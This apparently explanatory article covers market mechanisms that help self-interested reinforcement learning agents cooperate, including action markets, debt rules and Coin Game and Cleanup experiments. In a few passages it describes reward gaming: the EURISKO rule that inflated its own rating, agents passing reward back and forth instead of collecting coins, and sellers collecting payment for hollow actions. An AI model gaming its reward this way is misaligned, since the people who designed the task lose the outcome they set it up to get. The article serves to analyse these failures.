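# Market mechanisms for cooperation among many learning agents

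## Why do self-interested learning agents fail to cooperate?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, picks actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have earned the most reward so far. When each agent has its own reward, the group often ends up with less than it could have had. For example, the agents may use up a shared resource, or none of them may do a chore that everyone's reward depends on.

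Market mechanisms are one family of remedies for failures to cooperate. They let agents pay each other, hold shares in each other's rewards, sign contracts or impose fines, so that each agent's reward reflects how its actions affect others. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulated games, many of them tiny. Whether a market can help depends on why the agents fail to cooperate without one.

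### Learning alone in company

The usual model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function per agent. Both the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all the agents do at that step. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing: for each situation, it gives the probability of each action. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

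$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

Many of the experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps a number $Q_i(s,a)$, its Q-value, for each state $s$ and action $a$. This is its current estimate of the return it will get if it takes that action there and chooses the best-looking actions afterwards. Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r_i$ and lands in state $s'$. It first works out a fresh estimate $y$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ available next:

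$$y = r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)$$

Then it replaces the old number with a blend of old and fresh:

$$\text{new } Q_i(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the fresh one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an old estimate of 10 and a fresh one of 12, the updated estimate is 10.2. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally explores by picking another.

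In independent learning, each agent runs a rule like this on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022) note in *Stochastic Market Games* that this approach is popular where interests conflict because training needs no assumptions about the other agents' goals. The drawback is that the other agents keep changing while each agent learns how they behave, and Q-learning is guaranteed to settle on a good policy only in a fixed environment.

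The update also contains only $r_i$. Nobody else's reward appears anywhere in it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest game in which this omission causes harm has two agents, one state and two actions, cooperate and defect. In each cell, the first number is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
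| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is agent 1's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives agent 1 more whatever agent 2 does. The same is true for agent 2, so both defect and each gets 1.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. When the agents play once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Moving from there to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change in which someone gains and nobody loses. Here both agents' payoffs would rise from 1 to 3.

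The table also shows who loses when an agent defects. When agent 1 switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator, it gains 2 and agent 2 loses 3. Against a defector, it gains 1 and agent 2 loses 4. Economists call such a loss an external cost, because whoever causes it doesn't bear it. Schmid and colleagues attribute the failure of independent learners to these external costs. An agent gets no feedback on the losses it causes others, and would have no reason to act on such feedback unless someone compensated it. A perfect learner would do no better, since it would only find the dominant action faster.

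### Dilemmas that take many steps

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that, outside a payoff table, cooperativeness belongs to whole policies rather than single moves. They called games where this is true sequential social dilemmas. To test for one, they sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set by some measure of behaviour, then play the policies against each other and check whether the long-run returns form a social dilemma like the one in a payoff table.

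In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns no reward, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less often when apples were plentiful. So how aggressively independent learners behave depends partly on the environment.

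Two other games recur throughout this literature.

**Cleanup** comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, who played it with five agents on a grid:

- An apple gives 1 to the agent that collects it.
- Apples grow in a field, away from a river that supplies it with water. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step, until it covers 40% of the water.
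- The more waste, the slower the apples grow. At the 40% mark they stop.
- The river starts out saturated, so nobody eats until somebody cleans.
- An agent can remove waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning pays nothing.
- An agent can also fine another with a second beam, at a cost of 1 to itself and 50 to the target.

An agent that cleans the river makes apples grow for the agents in the field. As long as enough others clean, an agent does best by staying in the field.

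The **Coin Game** is simpler. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses a version in which two agents move on a five-by-five board where coins appear in two colours, one belonging to each agent. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. That loss is an external cost written into the rules.

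Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one set of agents on their own rewards and another on the sum of both agents' rewards. The agents trained on their own rewards learned to grab every coin and averaged 2 points a game, while those trained on the sum learned to leave each other's coins alone and averaged 68. Taking a coin of one's own colour adds 1 to the joint total and taking one of the other agent's colour subtracts 1, so agents that ignore colour should score near zero because they take about as many of each.

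Self-interested agents still fail to cooperate in newer versions of these games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the games in *SocialJax* to run fast on graphics processors, and trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. In Cleanup, agents that learned from their own rewards had an average return of 0, against 970 for agents that shared a common reward. In Coins the figures were 39 and 164. In an apple-harvesting game where a patch dies once someone takes its last apple, they were 67 and 420.

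A designer can sometimes give every agent a common reward instead of its own. But an agent rewarded for everyone's work has trouble telling which of its own actions helped, and it can receive the reward without contributing. If the agents have different owners, those owners may also lack access to each other's rewards or not want to merge them.

### How firm is the failure?

Theory unambiguously predicts mutual defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and simulations of simple learners mostly agree. Schmid and colleagues ran independent Q-learners through 1,000 runs of 4,000 consecutive plays each and found that they tended to end in mutual defection. Some experiments seem to show learners cooperating spontaneously, but those results need closer examination.

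*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two Q-learners with the payoffs above, a discount factor of 0.8 and no memory of earlier rounds. One pair started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost always and continued for about two million steps, so a run stopped after one million would have looked like a success. Cooperation then collapsed, and the pair eventually fell into endless oscillation.

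The cause is the update rule, which corrects only the estimate for the action just taken. Agents that nearly always cooperate have an up-to-date estimate for cooperation and an outdated, low one for defection. With a discount factor of 0.8, cooperating forever at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17 if the partner kept cooperating, but the agents defect so rarely that their estimate for defection stays too low for a long time.

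When agents explore more, they lose this illusion and stop cooperating. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed a close relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent can pay a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. When the game is played without memory, mutual defection is the only true equilibrium at any rate of exploration. Learning can also settle at a second point, with frequent cooperation, if agents choose at random less than a fraction $1 - \sqrt{c/b}$ of the time, which is half the time for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4. Agents reach this point if they start with optimistic estimates, and they stay there only because they try defection too rarely to value it correctly.

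Memory makes a bigger difference. An agent that can see the last round can answer defection with defection, and in infinitely repeated games the folk theorem guarantees a range of equilibria, including cooperative ones. But the theorem doesn't determine which of them learners will reach. The strategy that does best in these studies is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Geng and colleagues showed that it is stable under learning when the discount factor exceeds $c/(b-c)$, which is one third in the example just given.

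With the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift never sustains cooperation between agents that discount the future. An agent that defects once against a partner using this strategy gains 2 immediately. In the next round both defect, so the agent loses 2 compared with mutual cooperation, and after that both cooperate again. Because the loss comes one round later, discounting makes it smaller than the gain.

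Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, turned the question into how much of the time learners cooperate if they remember one round and never stop exploring. Write $R$ for the reward of mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating against a defector. Let $G = (T-R) + (P-S)$, which adds what defecting gains against a cooperator to what it gains against a defector. With exploration rate $\epsilon$, they predict that cooperation fills most of the time when the discount factor exceeds

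$$\frac{2G}{(1-\epsilon)\,[\,(2-\epsilon)(R-P)-\epsilon(T-S)\,]}$$

The formula is a rule of thumb, derived from how easily random fluctuations knock agents out of each equilibrium, but it classified 13,680 simulated settings well. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where always guessing the same answer earns at most 0.5. For payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the threshold is at least 1.5 at the exploration rates tested, and no discount factor can exceed 1, so defection should win. The temptation to defect is weaker if mutual cooperation yields 9 and defecting against a cooperator yields 10, with the other payoffs still 1 and 0. The threshold then drops to about 0.31 at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

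Exploration can even help cooperation if the environment punishes defection. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about two agents whose environment degrades after any defection and then gives no reward until it recovers. At a discount factor of 0.9, agents that explored little reached cooperation from only about half of the possible starting policies. Agents that explored moderately reached it from all of them, because they no longer got stuck defecting. Too much exploration also disrupted the habit of cooperating.

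Independent learners can cooperate if they remember past play, care enough about the future and face a mild enough temptation to defect, or if the environment punishes defection. But they often fail to cooperate even when they could. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several experiments in which agents frequently failed to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. PPO agents without an added mechanism also failed to cooperate in the repeated games of *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026).

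### Coase's argument for trade

When an agent doesn't bear the harm it causes, one solution is to let the victim offer it payment to change its behavior. The economist Ronald Coase gave this idea its classic form in his 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost". If rights are clearly defined and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will trade until they reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible.

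The Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate this. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 can gain 2 by defecting, which makes agent 2 lose 3. If agent 1 has the right to defect, agent 2 can pay it 2.5 not to. Agent 1 then ends up with 5.5 instead of 5, and agent 2 with 0.5 instead of 0. If agent 2 instead has a right to agent 1's cooperation, agent 1 would have to pay at least 3 to defect, which is more than it would gain, so it cooperates. Both agents cooperate in either case, and the assignment of rights affects only how they divide the total payoff.

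Schmid and colleagues apply this reasoning to learning agents. They argue that voluntary trades are Pareto improvements as long as they harm no one outside the trade, so self-interest should lead the group towards efficiency once agents can trade. Coase's argument also requires that the parties know what an action is worth to them, that they can rely on a bargain once it is struck, and that haggling does not use up the gains.

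A simulation can guarantee some of this. The designer writes the rights into the rules, and the environment transfers the reward, so nobody can cheat. Knowledge is harder to provide. A learning agent starts out not knowing its own payoffs, let alone anyone else's, and has to discover good trades by trial and error. Every possible offer adds to the list of things to try.

Cooperation is even harder with many agents. In Cleanup, when one agent pays a neighbour to clean the river, apples grow for all five agents, so each would be better off if another paid.

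## How is a market built into a learning environment?

Coase's bargainers can talk to each other. A learning agent can only pick actions and receive rewards, so a designer who wants agents to trade has to give them extra actions for making offers, and then adjust their rewards to match. Schmid and colleagues call the result a stochastic market game. It has three parts:

- an ordinary stochastic game, with its set of states $S$ and its usual actions, now called environmental actions
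- a set of market actions $A^m_i$ for each agent $i$
- a market function $\mathcal{M}$, which takes the state, everyone's market actions and everyone's rewards, and returns the rewards after trade.

For $N$ agents, the market function has the form

$$\mathcal{M}: S \times A^m_1 \times \dots \times A^m_N \times \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}^N$$

where $\mathbb{R}^N$ is a list of $N$ numbers, one reward per agent. The physical side of the game stays as it was. In Cleanup, a shot from the cleaning beam would remove the same waste whether or not anyone paid for it.

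At each step, an agent now chooses a pair of actions, such as "move left, and offer to pay agent 2 for cleaning". *Dezentrale Marktmechanismen zur Förderung kooperativen Verhaltens in selbstinteressierten Multiagentensystemen* (Schmid, 2022), a doctoral thesis in German that extends the paper, adds a price $p$ to the definition. It also makes the environmental actions an input to the market function, so that payments can depend on what agents did. The designer fixes the price beforehand, so agents decide whether to trade but don't negotiate it.

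Trades can be conditional or unconditional. A conditional trade transfers reward only if a specified event occurs, such as an agent performing some action or the game reaching some state. The main example is the action market, in which one agent gives another reward for performing a specified action. An unconditional trade transfers reward regardless of what the two agents do. In the shareholder market, for example, agents acquire fixed shares of each other's future rewards. Both kinds of trade need a buyer and a seller, so Schmid and colleagues don't count gifts of reward as a market, because the recipient offers nothing in return.

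### One step of training

With a market in place, a training step runs as follows:

1. Each agent's policy picks an environmental action and a market action.
2. The environment moves to the next state and works out the ordinary rewards.
3. The market function looks up the balance sheet, a table of who owes how much to whom. This table is part of the state.
4. It lists all offers to buy and all offers to sell, and registers a trade wherever agent $i$ wants to buy from $j$ and $j$ wants to sell to $i$.
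5. It transfers what the debtors can pay and enters the rest in the balance sheet.
6. Each agent learns from its adjusted reward, using the same learning rule as before.

A Q-learner's update stays the same except that the adjusted reward $r'_i$ replaces $r_i$. The adjusted reward brings other agents' interests into the calculation. If agent 2's cleaning benefits agent 1, and agent 1 pays for it, the payment raises agent 2's estimate of the value of cleaning.

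Matching works differently in the two kinds of market. In the shareholder market, both sides give a yes or a no. In the action market the buyer names an action, and the seller accepts simply by performing it. (Anyone who implements the published pseudocode should swap rows and columns in one of the two offer tables. As printed, it compares $i$'s offer to sell to $j$ with $i$'s own offer to buy from $j$.)

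All agents choose at the same time, so a seller in the action market acts before it knows whether anyone will pay. It can only learn from experience when payment is likely. This weakens the argument that trades are Pareto improvements because they are voluntary. Early in training, agents make offers at random and pay for actions they don't want or that the seller would have taken anyway. Schmid grants that the argument assumes both sides have already learned an optimal policy.

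### Three agents and a debt

Suppose agents 1 and 3 are in an apple field, agent 2 is near the river, and the price of an action is 1. The rewards in this example are made up.

At the first step, agents 1 and 3 each offer to pay agent 2 for cleaning, and agent 2 cleans. Agent 1 has just earned 3, so it pays 1. Agent 3 has earned nothing, so the balance sheet records that it owes agent 2 a reward of 1. At the second step, agent 1 repeats its offer, but agent 2 walks away from the river and no trade occurs. Agent 3 again earns nothing and still owes the 1. At the third step, nobody makes an offer. Agent 3 earns 4, and the market function takes 1 from it to pay agent 2.

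| Step | Rewards before trade (agents 1, 2, 3) | New trades | Agent 3's debt afterwards | Rewards after trade (agents 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 buys from 2; 3 buys from 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | none | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 4 | none | 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Total | 4, 0, 4 | | | 3, 2, 3 |

The three agents receive 8 in total with or without the market. Agent 2, which earned nothing from the environment, ends up with 2.

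The debt follows Schmid and colleagues' rule that an agent is solvent only when it has earned a positive reward, and otherwise owes the money until it earns one. Their pseudocode handles the whole settlement in a single line, and the rules don't cover some cases, such as an agent earning less than it owes or owing several others at once.

Some debts are never paid, because Schmid cancels any that remain when a new episode (one complete run of the game) starts. If agent 3 had earned nothing before the episode ended, agent 2 would never have received the second payment. An agent that expects no more reward before the end can exploit this to buy whatever it likes for free. In the action market, the seller can't refuse credit, since performing the action counts as agreeing to sell.

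Late payment also makes learning harder. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second payment is worth 0.81 to agent 2 when it cleans, and agent 2 has to connect the payment with something it did two steps earlier. Seeing the balance sheet would help, because it would show agent 2 that a payment was due. But agents may not observe the balance sheet, even when it is part of the state. In Schmid's version of the Coin Game, agents see everyone's position and the coin's position and colour, but not debts or remaining budgets.

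### Why the total should stay the same

In the example, every payment lowers one agent's reward by exactly as much as it raises another's. This property is called budget balance. If $x_{ij}$ is the amount that agent $i$ pays agent $j$ at some step, then

$$r'_i = r_i + \sum_{j} x_{ji} - \sum_{j} x_{ij}$$

Each payment adds to one agent's reward and subtracts the same amount from another's, so payments don't change the agents' total reward. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses the same accounting for two parties, such as an insurer that offers a client discounts for certain choices. A discount raises the client's reward and lowers the insurer's by the same amount, so the sum of the two doesn't change.

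The definition of the market function allows any rule that turns $N$ rewards into $N$ rewards, including one that lets two agents award each other 100 points at every step. Agents learning under that rule would have little reason to do anything but exchange these awards.

In EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, rules of thumb rated each other for "interestingness", and these ratings determined how much computing time each rule received. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes how one rule reached the top rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the program found interesting. As a remedy, the paper proposes a currency that participants can pass on but not create. Rules that merely rewarded each other would then run out of money, because they would also have to pay for their computing time.

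Schmid took up the warning after seeing trouble in his own experiments. His first runs set no limit on debt, and learning became very unstable, with results that varied widely from run to run. He found learning more stable when agents couldn't generate reward. This is an observation without figures, and it runs together two things that are worth separating. Suppose an agent that has earned nothing buys an action for 1:

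- Under the solvency rule nothing moves yet, and the buyer owes 1.
- If the market allows overdrafts, the buyer's reward drops to −1 and the seller's rises to 1. The total is still 0.
- If the market creates reward, the buyer stays at 0 and the seller gets 1. The total has risen to 1.

Only the last of these violates budget balance. Schmid and colleagues allow overdrafts as an option, and Schmid's Coin Game seems to use them, since he describes a purchase as giving the buyer a reward of −1.25. The instability in his early runs may therefore have come from large debts rather than from newly created reward.

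Budget balance alone also doesn't keep agents on task. Miller and Drexler's loops run out of money because they have to pay for computing, but trading in a stochastic market game is free. Two agents that pay each other 1 at every step break even, so they can continue forever. Something similar happened in early Coin Game experiments, where Schmid's agents stopped pursuing the coins and just passed reward back and forth.

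He suspects that the traded rewards obscured the rewards for the task, which is plausible given their sizes. The price was 1.25 and an episode lasted 100 steps, so if both agents had bought from each other at every step, 250 units of reward would have changed hands. Agents without a market collected a little over 30 coins per episode, each worth 1 unit. The trading agents were still learning what their actions were worth, so they may not have recognized, as a perfect learner would, that each pointless purchase lost them 1.25.

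Schmid's fix was a trading budget. Each agent could spend 2.5 per coin, enough for two purchases, and the budget was renewed only when a new coin appeared. Since a new coin appears only after someone has picked up the old one, agents that neglected the coins soon could no longer trade. With the budget, agents learned both to collect coins and to trade. By the end of training, two agents made about five trades per episode, which transferred 6.25 units of reward. However, the budget is another parameter that the designer has to choose well.

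Cooperation does not always require budget balance. Schmid cites a method in which each agent learns how much reward to give the others and may give away more than it has received. With one type of learning rule, this method provably leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Schmid objects on practical grounds that newly created reward is hard to justify in real applications. If the reward represents money, for example, somebody has to supply the extra amount.

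### The enforcer

These mechanisms are only partly decentralised, despite Schmid's title. Each agent chooses its own offers and learns from its own adjusted reward without knowing the others' goals. But one central function matches all the offers, keeps the accounts and transfers the rewards, while the designer sets the price and the debt rules. The function is closer to a clearing house that nobody can cheat than to a planner, because it does not assess which trades would be good for the group.

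Such an enforcer takes little work to add to a simulation. Schmid writes the market function as a separate piece of software and attaches it to an existing environment, which needs few changes. The idea comes from Miller and Drexler's "idealized market", where the rules work like laws of physics and a program can't steal because the system gives it no way to.

But Miller and Drexler didn't think such rules could prevent fraud, because the system would have to understand every promise to catch every broken one. The action market avoids this problem by keeping promises very simple. Its market function only checks whether the action an agent performed has the same label as the action someone wanted to buy. An action can pass that check even when the buyer gets nothing of value. In Cleanup, for example, an agent paid to fire its cleaning beam could collect the money for firing at clean water.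 The designer could make the payment depend on the amount of waste instead, but then the market function would have to determine which agent removed it.

Outside a simulation, the enforcer needs to see what every agent does, know what each one earns and be able to change the reward it learns from. The enforcer may not be able to do any of this when the agents have different owners. The solvency rule gives owners a reason to lie, because an owner who reports that its agent earned nothing can delay paying its debts. An owner could also report truthfully but train its agent on the original rewards, and the market would then have no effect on that agent's behaviour.

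### When reward cannot change hands

A deeper assumption is that one agent can give reward to another. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number the designer picked to steer training, and its scale is arbitrary. Without a market, multiplying all of one agent's rewards by ten doesn't change its best policy. In a market with a price of 1, however, the payment is now only a tenth as large relative to the agent's other rewards, so it affects the agent's choices much less. A fixed price is meaningful only if different agents' rewards are in comparable units, as they would be if they all stood for euros.

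Transfers may also cost something. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) allows for this and looks for the smallest exchange of reward that resolves a given dilemma. If a fifth of every payment is lost, a buyer has to pay 1.25 for the seller to receive 1, and trades with small gains are no longer worthwhile.

Agents can trade in something other than reward. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a virtual currency for agents that delegate tasks to each other. The currency is separate from the task rewards, and each agent's balance is part of the state and limits what the agent can pay. The currency is meant for cases where agents can't transfer rewards but can transfer an internal budget.

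The balance also serves as a short record of the past. Lu and colleagues use a two-step game to show why a record matters. At the first step, agent A can give up 0.1 so that B gains 1. At the second, B can give A 9 without losing anything. If B's choice can depend only on the current state, B can't reward A for having helped, and B's expected return is 5 in every equilibrium without randomised choices. Letting B take the past into account allows an equilibrium in which A helps and B returns the favour, with expected returns of 8.9 for A and 6 for B.

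Cooperation is easier in this example than in most, because B loses no reward by returning the favour. If B lost even 0.1, it would refuse at the last step, and A would have no reason to help at the first. Tokens alone can't fix this. A token is worthless at the final step of a game, so no agent should give up reward to get one. An agent at the step before should then expect nobody to accept its tokens, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Q-learners don't reason like this, but their estimates can reach the same result, as the low value of a token at the last step spreads to earlier ones. A currency therefore needs either a game without a known end or someone who eventually exchanges the tokens for something the agents value, which is again a transfer of reward.

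With tokens, the designer also has to set the price, and a price that works can fail when the rewards change. A payment of 1.25 is enough to persuade an agent that gives up a reward of 1 by cleaning, but not if the apples it misses become twice as valuable. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) replaces fixed amounts with differences. An agent that did at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what reward it got. Each neighbour replies with the gap between its own recent average and that number, and the gap adjusts the rewards of both. If all rewards double, so do the gaps. But this method again changes the rewards themselves, and it depends on agents reporting them honestly.

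Agents can also get rich if their money lasts. In Schmid's experiments they cannot, because debts disappear after each episode and trading budgets reset with each coin. If budgets carried over, he expects that some agents might become too poor to complete their own tasks even while the system as a whole ran efficiently. He suggests that markets among AI agents may need regulation for that reason.

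## What happens when agents pay each other for particular actions?

*Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the action market, where agents pay each other for specific actions. The buyer pays the seller only if the seller takes the action at the same step as the offer. Otherwise the offer lapses.

With two agents and a price $p$, the rewards after trade are

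$$r'_1 = r_1 - p\,\delta_{12} + p\,\delta_{21}$$

$$r'_2 = r_2 - p\,\delta_{21} + p\,\delta_{12}$$

Here $\delta_{12}$ is 1 if agent 2 took the action that agent 1 offered to pay for, and 0 otherwise. $\delta_{21}$ is defined the same way with the agents swapped. Each agent loses $p$ when it buys and gains $p$ when it sells. The formula in Schmid's thesis contains only the deductions. Taken literally, it would mean that sellers never receive the payments and so have no reason to sell.

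Suppose a coin is worth 1 to a yellow agent and 2 to a blue one. If both step forward, each gets the coin half the time, so their expected rewards are 0.5 and 1. If the blue agent instead pays the yellow one 1 to step back, the blue agent gets the coin for certain and keeps 2 − 1 = 1, and the yellow agent also has 1. The expected total rises from 1.5 to 2.

Schmid describes this as an improvement for both agents, but the blue agent, which is the buyer, already expected 1 without the trade. At this price the seller gets the whole gain, and the buyer has no reason to trade. At a price of 0.75 both would gain, with the seller getting 0.75 and the buyer 1.25.

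### Two games with two actions each

The 2018 experiments began with a payoff table in which one agent can do the other a large favour. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Action 1 is dominant for both agents, and each earns 0.5 if both take it. If agent 2 switched to action 2, agent 1 would earn 4 and agent 2 would earn nothing. If agent 1 paid agent 2 1 unit of reward for switching, they would earn 3 and 1, so both would be better off than if both took action 1.

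Schmid and colleagues ran pairs of Q-learners 100 times for 2,500 steps each. Without a market, both agents in a pair drifted towards action 1. With a market, their combined reward fell for about 1,000 steps while they tried out offers, then climbed well above the level reached without trade. By the end, the agents were trading in most steps, though not every run reached the best outcome.

The agents' value estimates were still far from converged when these runs stopped. Each agent had six combinations of action and offer to evaluate, and a combination that it tries a sixth of the time gets about 400 updates in 2,500 steps. At the learning rate of 0.001, 400 updates move an estimate only a third of the way to a fixed target. The experiment shows that agents can find a good trade, but it is too short to show whether they keep to it.

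In *Stochastic Market Games*, Schmid and colleagues asked how much conflict there must be between two agents before a market helps. In their Conflict game, both players choose C or D, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how far their interests diverge:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | $R_1,\ R_2-\alpha$ | $0,\ \alpha$ |
| **Player 1: D** | $0,\ \alpha$ | $R_1,\ R_2-\alpha$ |

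Here $R_1 = 0.375$ and $R_2 = 2.625$. At $\alpha = 0$ both players want to match, so they only have to coordinate. As $\alpha$ grows, matching becomes worse for player 2 and mismatching becomes better. Once $\alpha$ passes 1.31, player 2 prefers to mismatch while player 1 still wants to match. No pair of fixed choices is then stable, because one player always wants to switch.

The players earn $3-\alpha$ in total when they match and $\alpha$ when they don't. The best total falls from 3 to 1.5 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1.5, then climbs back to 3 at $\alpha = 3$. At that point, a mismatch gives player 2 a reward of 3 while player 1 loses only 0.375, so player 2 could easily pay player 1 for it. If the players chose at random, they would average 1.5 in total at every level of conflict.

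Schmid and colleagues trained Q-learners in 25 runs of 4,000 steps at each level of $\alpha$. Without a market, the agents achieved the best total up to about $\alpha = 1.5$, then fell increasingly far behind it. With a market, they were at or near the best total at all levels. Schmid's thesis reports a similar experiment with 20 levels and 20 runs, scored on the last 500 steps. In that experiment, agents with a market fell short of the best total only around the turning point.

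The payoffs may explain this. At $\alpha = 1.6$, a mismatch raises player 2's payoff by about 0.58 and lowers player 1's by 0.375, so only a price between those numbers benefits both. A fixed price can easily fall outside this narrow range. Missing the range also reduces the total payoff only slightly, because near the turning point every outcome has a total close to 1.5.

### Buying a step back in the Coin Game

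The Coin Game is a harder test, because agents have to move around a board and the benefit of a trade may arrive several steps later. Recall that any coin gives 1 to the agent that takes it, and that the coin's owner loses 2 if someone else does. Schmid and colleagues let agents buy only one thing, a step back, meaning any move that takes the seller farther from the current coin. (The thesis reports the same data but describes offers for each of the four directions, which would give agents many more choices.)

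An agent that leaves the other agent's coin alone gives up 1. The coin's owner avoids a loss of 2 and may also gain 1 by collecting the coin, so the other agent's choice can be worth up to 3 to the owner. The price of 1.25 lies between these values.

Each agent trained its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. In the four-agent version, each agent had its own colour, and the rules were otherwise the same.

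| | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 80 | 10 |
| Episodes per run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Coins taken by their owner, with market | about two in three | nearly 80% |
| Coins taken by their owner, without market | about one in three | under 40% |
| Combined reward, with market | positive | positive |
| Combined reward, without market | near zero | negative |
| Trades per episode at the end | about 5 | under 5 |

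With two agents, both benefited from the market to a similar extent. But the claim that only one in three coins went to their owners without a market is doubtful. Agents without a market collected just over 30 coins per episode. If only a third had gone to their owners, the combined reward would have been about −10 (10 coins adding 1 each and 20 subtracting 1 each), but it stayed close to zero. That implies about half went to their owners, as expected of agents that ignore colour.

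The market also reduced the number of coins collected, to about 12 per episode. Owners took two thirds of these, or 8 coins, and the other agent took 4, for a combined reward of about 4. Without a market, both numbers were probably closer to 15. So the agents collected fewer of their own coins with the market, and the entire gain in reward came from taking fewer of each other's.

Schmid interprets the smaller number as efficiency, since the agents earn more with less effort. But moving carries no penalty in this game, so an uncollected coin is lost reward. Two agents that collected 30 coins and never took each other's would have earned 30. The market raised their earnings only a small part of the way to that total.

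The choice of product may be partly to blame, because agents were paid for distance from the coin whether or not its owner then picked it up. An agent could even step towards a coin and back again to be paid twice, the most the trading budget allowed.

The result with four agents is more impressive, since chance alone would give owners only a quarter of their coins. However, it comes from only ten runs, and payments can't explain it directly. Paying all three rivals to step back would cost an owner 3.75, more than its coin is worth to it, and its budget covered only two of them. The agents made fewer than five trades per episode, so they must have left most of each other's coins alone without being paid.

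### Why buyers stop paying

In both versions of the Coin Game, the number of trades shot up early in training and then declined. Some of the early trades were just random offers. Schmid also suspects that sellers became conditioned, and describes a cycle:

1. Early on, agents make many offers at random, so a seller learns that stepping away from the other agent's coin often earns a reward.
2. The buyer stops making an offer now and then, as part of its exploration. The seller steps away anyway, and the buyer saves 1.25.
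3. The buyer learns to stop paying. The seller carries on out of habit, because its estimates change slowly.
4. Eventually the seller's estimate for stepping away drops so far that taking the coin looks better, and it starts taking the other agent's coins again.
5. The buyer once more has a reason to pay.

How fast the agents cycle depends on how fast they learn. In their 2018 paper, Schmid and colleagues had already suggested that buyers might be speculating on getting cooperation for free, and warned that the resulting distrust could endanger later trades.

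The cause is the timing of the offer. Buyer and seller choose at the same moment, so an offer can't change what the seller does at that step. It only determines whether the buyer pays. If the seller takes the named action, the buyer would have been better off without the offer, and if the seller does something else, the offer made no difference. As long as the price is positive, no payment ever occurs in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the agents end up with an outcome that was already an equilibrium without the market. (With a negative price the incentive reverses, because the agent that makes the offer receives the money.)

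In the first payoff table, for example, agent 1 gets 3 when agent 2 takes action 2 and agent 1 pays for it, but would get 4 by withholding the offer. If agent 2 expects no payment, however, it gets 0 from action 2 and 0.5 from action 1, so it goes back to action 1. Both agents are then worse off than with the trade, and agent 1 can't fix this by promising to pay, since the game doesn't allow promises.

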